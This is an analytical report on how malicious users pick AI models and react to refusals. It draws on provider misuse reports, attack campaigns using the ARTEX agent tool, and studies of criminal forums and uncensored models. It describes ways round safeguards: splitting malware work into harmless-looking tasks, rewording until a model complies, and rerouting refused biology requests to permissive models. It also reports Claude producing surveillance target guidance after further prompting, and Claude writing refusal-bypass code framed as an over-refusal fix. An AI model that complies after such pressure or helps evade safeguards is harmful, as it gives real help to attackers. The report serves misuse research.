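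An Iranian malware developer made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The developer then broke the work into ordinary-looking web programming tasks and spread them over later sessions, where the safeguards were less consistent. The finished tools included a program that records keystrokes and takes screenshots on a victim's computer.

A user in a group of accounts linked to Chinese police and state security asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia also met refusals. It negotiated milder wording and kept building the same system.

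Refusals sometimes changed what the user got. A Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator published claims from anonymous sources instead.

The Mexican government breach followed a similar course. Claude refused at first and then complied. The intruder also used ChatGPT, but to supplement Claude rather than replace it.

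These cases fit the hypothesis that attackers pick a capable model and then try to get around its refusals. They are weaker evidence on how often attackers switch models, because Anthropic can't see what a user does on another company's service. Suppose Claude refuses 100 attackers, of whom 40 reword their requests, 40 move to another model and 20 give up. Anthropic would see 40 people reword their requests and 60 stop sending them, so a report on the misuse it found would include many cases of rewording and none of switching, although the two were equally common.

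Attackers' behaviour after a ban is more informative, because coming back takes effort. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of secretly using Claude's answers to train its own models, lost a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. These users kept returning to Claude even though they had other models available, including Alibaba's own. Again, anyone who left for good is missing from Anthropic's records.

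### DeepSeek and the ARTEX campaigns

Some attackers used permissive models for most of their work. Several ran ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing tool that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. Its user sets the goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. ARTEX has no model of its own. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, its documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or to any service with an OpenAI-compatible interface. Someone who runs ARTEX on DeepSeek has therefore chosen DeepSeek over other models.

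From late September to early October 2026, an attacker used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes the servers behind the campaign. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacker had left ARTEX settings, Claude Code session histories and memory files in open folders on those servers. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions.

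Models from all three developers had done badly in tests of refusals or jailbreaks, so an attacker looking for low refusal rates might well have picked them.

But the reported findings include no refusal, and other explanations fit at least as well. CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that the attacker is a Chinese speaker, and ARTEX is a Chinese tool, so a Chinese model may have been the obvious choice. Developers often use "flash" in the names of lighter, cheaper models, which suggests price mattered. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so access may have mattered too. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller.

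Claude's part in this attack is uncertain. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Claude, but it can run on other companies' models, as it did here with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Its name in a log is therefore only weak evidence that Claude was used. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) says that the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and had it draft a résumé. Bot Mutiny points out that the findings don't identify the model behind every session.

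A more experienced group made a similar choice later in October. Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed the group got into nine of them and carried out further activity. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Investigators recovered transcripts in which the operator gave instructions at decision points, but the published findings don't include a refusal.

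Price is a strong alternative explanation for attackers' choice of model. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $7,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens and $420 at 30 cents. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* adds that the group may have cut its costs further by running models on its own computers. It could do this with DeepSeek's downloadable weights but not with Claude or GPT-6. The group may also have supplemented these models with paid subscriptions to other advanced ones.

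Many other groups have adopted ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen six named groups using it, including Salt Typhoon, which broke into US telecommunications companies. Google's investigators have found extortion gangs using it since late August. Neither company's reported findings show why anyone chose a particular model. If groups copy each other's ARTEX settings, one early user's choice of DeepSeek could spread without any later user comparing refusal rates.

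The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported in August 2026 that attackers favoured DeepSeek for its weak safeguards, but also for its price and adaptability. This is an analyst's judgement, which is weaker evidence than an attacker's own words. TeamT5 had not seen attackers use Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model that helped with exploit development without objection in government tests. Looking for the most capable Chinese model or a willing one would not explain why attackers would pass over Kimi K3. Price, habit and the work of setting up a new model are more likely reasons.

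### Several models in one operation

An attacker who uses two models may be dividing the work between them. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a suspected Chinese state campaign against governments and companies in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that used DeepSeek-v4-pro for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same campaign was discovered through another open folder, which contained the operators' logs. The operators may have wanted a model that wouldn't refuse to plan the attacks and a well-made program to carry them out. But Claude Code can run on DeepSeek, so they may have used only one company's model.

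Anthropic's cases include clearer examples of attackers dividing work between models. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. It used a small model from another company to suggest short replies for its human workers to use, and a third model to edit profile pictures. Claude couldn't generate pictures, so the Bangladeshi propagandist had it write image descriptions and probably sent those to another model. In both cases, each model did a job for which it was cheap or well suited, and refusals don't explain the arrangement.

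The name of a model in an attacker's files can also be wrong. Anthropic found a criminal reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic also says DeepSeek secretly forwarded some requests to Claude, choosing users who reached DeepSeek through programs such as Claude Code. It counted more than 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek's operation in 14 days of July 2026, though some of these may not have been forwarded requests.

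An attacker who chose DeepSeek that month could therefore have received answers and refusals from Claude. Nothing indicates that this happened in the later ARTEX campaigns, and the accusation comes from a competitor, Anthropic. But a settings file that names DeepSeek proves only that the attacker requested DeepSeek, not that DeepSeek answered. The file is still useful evidence of which model the attacker preferred.

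### Stolen access

Some attackers used whatever model they had a stolen API key for. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model and bills the key's owner. Hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took API keys from their victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

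An attacker with a stolen key has less reason to choose a cheap or private model, because the victim pays for the tokens and the provider's records point to the victim. Anthropic's models may appear in these cases simply because many companies had left keys to them where thieves could find them.

A Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI company's test system, took keys for several providers' models, and then attacked about thirty more AI companies in four days. The criminal's stated goal was to get into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. This case is good evidence that some criminals will work hard to get a more capable model, because an attacker who cared most about avoiding refusals could have downloaded an uncensored one.

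### No hacking found on the most protected models

Anthropic found attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for malicious hacking, but none using Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against it. Anyone could buy Fable, so some attackers should have turned up there if they chose the most capable model they could get. Anthropic attributes the difference to the safeguards. The safeguards may have stopped attackers, or attackers may have heard about them and used other models.

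The finding is weaker than it looks, because Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and Mythos was never open to the general public. Suppose Fable handled 10% of the relevant use of Claude over the whole period, and Anthropic found 20 hacking operations, each using only one model. If attackers were as likely as anyone else to use Fable, the chance that none of the operations would have used Fable is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Anthropic gives neither Fable's share of use nor the total number of operations, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

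Some requests blocked on Fable go to an older model, so an attacker who started on Fable might also be recorded as a user of Opus, depending on how Anthropic counts. Some misuse may have gone undetected, especially if attackers split it into small tasks, as the Iranian developer did.

Anthropic's account of Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, is better evidence that Fable's safeguards change behaviour. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking ability of leading American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. Zhipu first tried Fable but gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, according to Anthropic expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

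This is the only published case that includes an obstacle, a switch to another model and a reason for the switch. It also shows how willingness and capability can both affect the choice of model. Zhipu wanted answers worth copying, so a weak model that never refused would have been of little use. It turned to another leading model to solve its hacking challenges and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

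A criminal trying to break into one network may choose differently from Zhipu, which was building a product. Anthropic's account also calls for caution because Anthropic competes with Zhipu and describes the employees' reasoning without quoting them.

### Biological research and other kinds of misuse

Much less is known about how people choose models for harmful purposes other than hacking. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its services for biological weapons. It describes five cases, all involving working scientists, and doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

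In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that provided American models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developer had noticed that refusals annoyed these customers and built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

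Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days. The developer then changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start, and added a test that failed if Claude received a prompt it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

Switching here takes no effort from the user, and a scientist on the platform might not notice it. If such software becomes common, nearly all blocked users could end up switching, including people who would never have looked for another model themselves. The case is strong evidence that the developer switched models because of refusals, but weaker evidence about malicious users, since scientists with harmless projects would want the same feature.

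Another researcher spent several weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. The thousands of messages they exchanged were all with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic concludes that the filters on its stronger models forced the researcher to use weaker ones. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't describe a blocked request followed by a move to Sonnet 4. The one change it describes, from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5, happened because Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help, so if it is right about the filters, they did some good even though they didn't stop the work.

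In the other three cases, on poxviruses, venoms and toxins, Claude's biology filter mostly did not block the work, so the researchers had little reason to switch models. One researcher used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

For propaganda, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons, the most detailed accounts also come from Anthropic. They cover what people did with Claude but seldom why they chose it. For example, a group in Yemen kept using Claude to write guidance software for rockets even though Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. It may have kept using Claude because Claude was unusually good at programming, because it still got enough help, or because it had no better option.

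### The cases by grade of evidence

The table lists the cases that bear most directly on whether refusals drive attackers' choice of model, with the strongest evidence for this first.

| Case | Refusal or block | What happened next | Evidence that refusals drove the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's copying of hacking ability | Fable's safeguards degraded the results | Moved to two models it judged less protected | Obstacle, switching and a reported reason |
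| Biology research platform | Yes | Software rerouted requests to permissive models | Refusal followed by switching |
| Telegram app attacker | Yes | Argued, then moved to an uncensored model | Refusal followed by switching |
| Attackers tracked by TeamT5 | None reported | Used DeepSeek | Analysts' explanation, which also cites price |
| South Korean bank attacker | None reported | Used DeepSeek, GLM and Grok | Use of permissive models only |
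| Vapor Panda | None reported | Used mostly DeepSeek | Use of a permissive model only |
| Mexican government breach | Yes | Claude later complied; ChatGPT was a supplement | Against: stayed after a refusal |
| Botnet operator | Yes, after building the tool | Kept arguing | Against: stayed after a refusal |
| Iranian malware developer | Nine of ten open requests | Split the work into smaller tasks | Against: stayed after a refusal |
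| Thief seeking unreleased Claude | None reported | Attacked about thirty AI companies | Against: sought capability |

None of these investigations compares attackers' use of two otherwise similar models or compares attackers with ordinary users. DeepSeek may be popular with Chinese-speaking programmers in general.

### Who is missing from the records

Careful attackers delete their logs and don't leave folders open on the internet. Talos, CrowdStrike and the researchers who found the campaign in Thailand and Taiwan all relied on attackers' mistakes. Careless attackers may be less likely to plan ahead and test several models, so the recovered logs could understate how often attackers do this.

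Another reason ARTEX users are easy to catch is that the tool does not hide its activity by default, and its rapid bursts of requests stand out in a victim's logs. Attackers who use quieter tools, perhaps with other models, are less likely to appear in reports. DeepSeek's share of the published cases may therefore be larger than its share of attacks.

The largest gap in this evidence is private use, where attackers run models on their own computers. Genians, a South Korean security firm, found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky has used and experimented with language models this way. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says the group's tools helped it analyse stolen data and improve its phishing. Providers cannot see such use or count the refusals that came before it. The group may run models locally for secrecy, since stolen data never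 leaves its machines. If many attackers switch to private copies after a refusal, investigators will find few of them, and rewording refused requests will look more common than it is.

The investigators also have commercial interests. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to stress how easily safeguards fail. Anthropic gains if readers believe Fable is safe and that Chinese developers behave badly. Its admissions that Claude helped build surveillance tools and propaganda systems are more credible because they make its product look worse.

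Other providers' reports are limited in the same way as Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Korean-language accounts that tried to use ChatGPT to develop malware, but a report based on one provider's records can't show what users do on other services after a ban. Providers could track these users by combining their records. Anthropic found a Kenyan political influence operation on Claude after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. The two companies may know which model the operator used first and whether a refusal or a ban came before the operator used the second, but Anthropic's account doesn't include this information.

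## What criminal forums and markets show

Logs and company investigations mostly record people who got as far as an attack. Criminal forums also attract less skilled people, who ask how to get started and complain when a tool fails. Forum members talk most about mainstream models, and some products that sellers advertise as criminal AI secretly run on those models. Many members have shown interest in models that never refuse, but few report finding them very useful.

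### Three and a half years of forum posts

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Their search terms included "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language instructions). They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. A later update extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads.

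A program sorted the first set of threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Two researchers then read 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random, 300 drawn from across the topics, and 2,603 that a small open-weight model had identified as discussions of coding with AI. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions. Without the random threads, the model's selection would have made AI-assisted coding look far more common than it was.

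The researchers use "dark AI" to mean chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards and often as specially trained for crime. WormGPT is the best-known example. Until late 2024, developers advertised new dark AI products on most major forums. Members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with the tools. When one much-publicised product closed, its apparent developers admitted that it was just a chatbot without restrictions. They said anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT, or could use the same free open-weight model they had used.

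Talk of dark AI has fallen since early 2024, and discussion of jailbreaks for mainstream models has largely replaced it. After late 2024, forum members grew frustrated with these jailbreaks too, because working ones were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many said that DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than the American models, which matches the test results. Others began sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models that run on a user's own computer, where no provider can block them. But these models were slower, much less capable, and needed expensive hardware.

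These posts suggest that some people look for another model after a refusal, although they don't show how many switched. Most of the discussion was still about mainstream models. ChatGPT appeared in more threads than any other product the researchers searched for, while WormGPT never appeared in more than 25 at a time. Mentions of Claude rose quickly in early 2026, as many members began using it for programming.

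Most of this programming was ordinary work, such as building a website for an illegal business, which gives even a strict model like Claude little reason to refuse. Claude's popularity therefore shows that much criminal work doesn't require a permissive model, but it is weaker evidence that criminals prefer a strict model for openly harmful requests. One jailbreak from spring 2026 used a more compliant model to get past Claude's refusals. Its user presumably wanted Claude's abilities, since they already had a model that would answer.

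The trends rest on small numbers. None of the 11 AI topics ever passed 100 threads a month, and the sorting program failed to place 43.7% of the threads on a set of boards devoted to AI. A drop in discussion can also reflect either success or failure. Hughes and colleagues treat the decline in threads about AI-written web articles as a likely sign of success, because people stop asking for help once a method works, but they treat the decline in dark AI threads as a sign of failure. The threads support this distinction, since members described making money from articles but hardly ever reported a success with dark AI. Still, someone with working malware has more reason to keep quiet about it than someone who runs a spam blog.

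### Do safeguards hold novices back?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to keep misuse from growing in scale, even when individuals can get around them fairly easily. They don't claim that safeguards stop motivated attackers. There is good evidence that safeguards take up people's time. Forum members kept looking for jailbreaks that soon stopped working, and their complaints are more believable than boasts would be, because admitting failure doesn't raise anyone's status on a hacking forum.

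It is much less clear that this friction prevented crimes, because novices also got little from products with no safeguards. Forum members said that users need to know some programming to ask for the right thing and to fix mistakes in the result. Beginners can also get ready-made attack scripts on the same forums, some of them free, so they have less need for a model.

Suppose 1,000 novices try to write malware with a strict model and 20 succeed. If 25 would have succeeded with an equally capable model that never refused, the safeguards made almost no difference. If 200 would have succeeded, the safeguards prevented most of the harm. Forum posts provide some evidence about how many novices succeed with the strict model, but none about how many would have succeeded without refusals. The failure of dark AI products doesn't settle the question either, because at least some ran on models much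 weaker than the best hosted ones.

Image generators provide better evidence. In 2023, a forum seller charged $1 for each fake nude picture of a real person. Customers would have had little reason to pay if mainstream tools had made such pictures on request. In early 2026, xAI's Grok had very few restrictions, and people used it to make sexualised pictures of real people on a scale that led to calls for a ban. This supports the researchers' view that an easily available tool does more harm than one that takes effort to misuse. But removing safeguards might help novice hackers less, because using malware takes skill, whereas making a picture with an unrestricted tool takes none.

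Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, gave a different assessment in November 2025. It said that the underground market for AI tools had matured that year and that the tools lowered the barrier for less sophisticated criminals. Part of the disagreement comes from the evidence each group used. Google described what the tools on sale were designed to do, which doesn't show whether they worked for buyers, while the Cambridge researchers looked for customers who said the tools had worked.

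### Uncensored models and their links to crime

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face. The site hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing them one at a time, at ten minutes or more each, would have taken more than 13 years. The researchers instead looked for models that were built from an uncensored one or trained on data chosen to make them comply, because such models are probably uncensored too.

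The researchers collected 17,104 models by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models. A program trained on 2,436 labelled examples classified 11,598 of the models as uncensored. To check the results, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, and the ordinary ones 23%. Searching for such phrases is a crude test, but two automated judges also rated the uncensored models' answers as far more harmful. The uncensored models answered 89% of the malware requests.

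About three-quarters of these 11,598 models are compressed copies of others, so they are less varied than the total suggests. The total also includes general-purpose models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded of all.

Lin and colleagues then looked for evidence of criminal use in three places.

| Where they looked | Examined | Used or discussed uncensored models | Classed as malicious | For hacking or malicious code |
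|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directories of AI apps | 853 apps | 52 | 43 | 10 |
| GitHub | 1,045 projects | 229 | 14 | None |
| Three criminal forums | 16,106 listings | 32 | Not counted | Not counted |

The paper's abstract mentions hundreds of malicious applications, but its detailed counts total 57. Most of these offer erotic role-play or stories. Some of that material involves the sexual abuse of children, but much of the rest may be legal adult fiction. The evidence linking uncensored models to hacking consists of ten web apps and some of the 32 forum listings. Twenty of those listings promote an application, and the others are mostly instructions for building one.

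The true numbers are probably higher. The researchers could identify the underlying models for only 65 of 188 candidate apps, and a search for model names misses any seller who has renamed the model. Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, had renamed two of its models. The search also misses people who use an uncensored model privately.

About 71% of the 52 web apps offered ordinary or closed models, such as GPT-4o, alongside uncensored ones. Muah.AI charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and its more expensive plans included GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1. Some customers of this uncensored service were apparently willing to pay more for a stronger model, although those plans also added features such as voice calls.

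### Criminal AI that runs on commercial models

Many criminal AI services can depend on a few models. In an earlier study, Zilong Lin and other researchers examined 212 malicious services and identified only eight models behind them.

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Xanthorox had no model of its own, although its seller advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware, ransomware and phishing messages by itself. The seller had connected several free, open-source programs to commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, and used jailbreaks to get harmful help from them. Google shut down the Google accounts and projects that the service used.

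Xanthorox sent at least some of its customers' requests to Google, so they didn't get the privacy they had paid for. The service also depended on accounts that a provider could close at any time. But it was convenient, because the seller had already assembled the tools and found the jailbreaks.

The seller advertised a private model that would not refuse, evidently expecting customers to want one, but chose to build the product on commercial models and deal with their refusals. Google says that threat actors struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones instead. Google's account doesn't include how often Gemini refused Xanthorox's requests, so it is hard to tell how well the seller's approach worked.

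Other products are harder to assess. In April 2026, a seller introduced Apex AI as a tool for payment-card fraud, hacking and malware. The security company Sophos describes it in *AI in the underground* but did not test the seller's claims. Apex AI could be a modified open-weight model, another resold commercial model or a product that barely works.

Sophos has also seen more advertisements since January 2026 from people who want to hire or work with AI specialists, including prompt engineers. This suggests that many criminals can't get what they want from AI by themselves. They may need help with jailbreaks, programming or both, so the advertisements don't show how much of the difficulty comes from refusals.

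### The trade in accounts and keys

People buy other people's chatbot accounts even though this doesn't remove the model's refusals. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots, along with requests for help evading bans. Many buyers had reached their usage limits and wanted a cheaper premium account. One seller in Sophos's research offered API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and quickly attracted interest, despite being new to the market.

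This seller offered access to ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers have done best in tests, and to Grok, which has often done badly. If customers had cared only about refusals, keys for ChatGPT and Claude would have been hard to sell. In 2026, the Cambridge researchers also saw more scams offering fake access to Claude. This is further evidence of demand for Claude, because scammers usually imitate products people want.

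Some of the keys are stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report describes thieves who take API keys from poorly secured open-source AI tools and supply a thriving black market.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that threat actors use software that opens accounts automatically and exploits free trials. They also pool accounts from several providers behind a single connection. One China-linked group used such tools to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google says both state-backed groups and criminals still use commercial models, even though specialised criminal tools are on sale.

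Cheap accounts make bans less of a deterrent. If a replacement costs $10, a 20% chance of losing an account costs the attacker $2 on average, compared with $100 in the earlier example. Pooling can also hide misuse by spreading one person's requests over many accounts, so no single account shows the whole pattern. Google suggests that providers look for the pooling services' network traffic.

Some people who buy accounts have no criminal purpose and simply want a cheaper subscription or live where the provider doesn't offer its service. Google notes that two of the platforms thieves steal keys from are popular with people who face censorship. The trade is good evidence that people will pay for capable models that sometimes refuse, but it doesn't show how many buyers make harmful requests.

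### What posts and advertisements can prove

An advertisement proves that someone tried to sell something. Sales are evidence that people want what the seller promised, but not that the product works or runs on the model the seller named. Praise from other members adds little, since it may come from the seller's friends or other accounts. A post about a model's refusal is more informative, but it seldom includes what the user did next.

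The absence of posts is hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had given criminals a large advantage, forum members would have started selling tools and guides based on it. They found almost no such market, and no credible account of a member using a model to find a new vulnerability. Their argument is reasonable for people who use public forums, but they acknowledge that their data leave out invitation-only groups and larger threat actors. Sophos also warns that some people may be experimenting without posting about it.

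Some of the trade has also moved elsewhere. The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* from Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, finds that criminal AI offers are overwhelmingly on messaging services such as Telegram and on open-source sites. Flashpoint also sees more individuals running automated tools on their own computers, which reduces their need for underground services. Part of the decline in forum talk about dark AI could therefore reflect a move to other channels rather than a loss of interest.

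### Data from before the autumn attacks

Both academic studies predate the agent-based attacks of autumn 2026. Lin and colleagues last updated their data in July 2025, and the Cambridge forum data end on 10 July 2026. ARTEX, the tool used in several of the autumn campaigns, appeared on GitHub in July 2026. The dated posts in Sophos's research are from March and April.

Earlier, forum members had used AI agents mostly for dull administrative work and for running bots. By September, Google was warning that AI gave attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompting to systems in which several agents work autonomously.

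ARTEX also shows why a lack of forum sales is weak evidence that attackers aren't using a tool. It is free and spread through GitHub, so attackers could adopt it without anyone selling it on a forum. But its known users include state-backed groups and extortion gangs, which Hughes and colleagues largely did not study, so its spread doesn't contradict their finding that novices gain little from AI.

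The complaint that private models are much weaker is probably the most outdated. GLM-5.3, which came out after the forum data end, is not far behind the best American models on cyber tasks, and altered copies of it rarely refuse. Most forum members could not run it at home, but a seller could rent the hardware and charge for access. Customers would then get roughly what Xanthorox's seller falsely promised, a capable model that seldom refuses and that no AI company can monitor. The forum data cannot show whether anyone is selling such a service.
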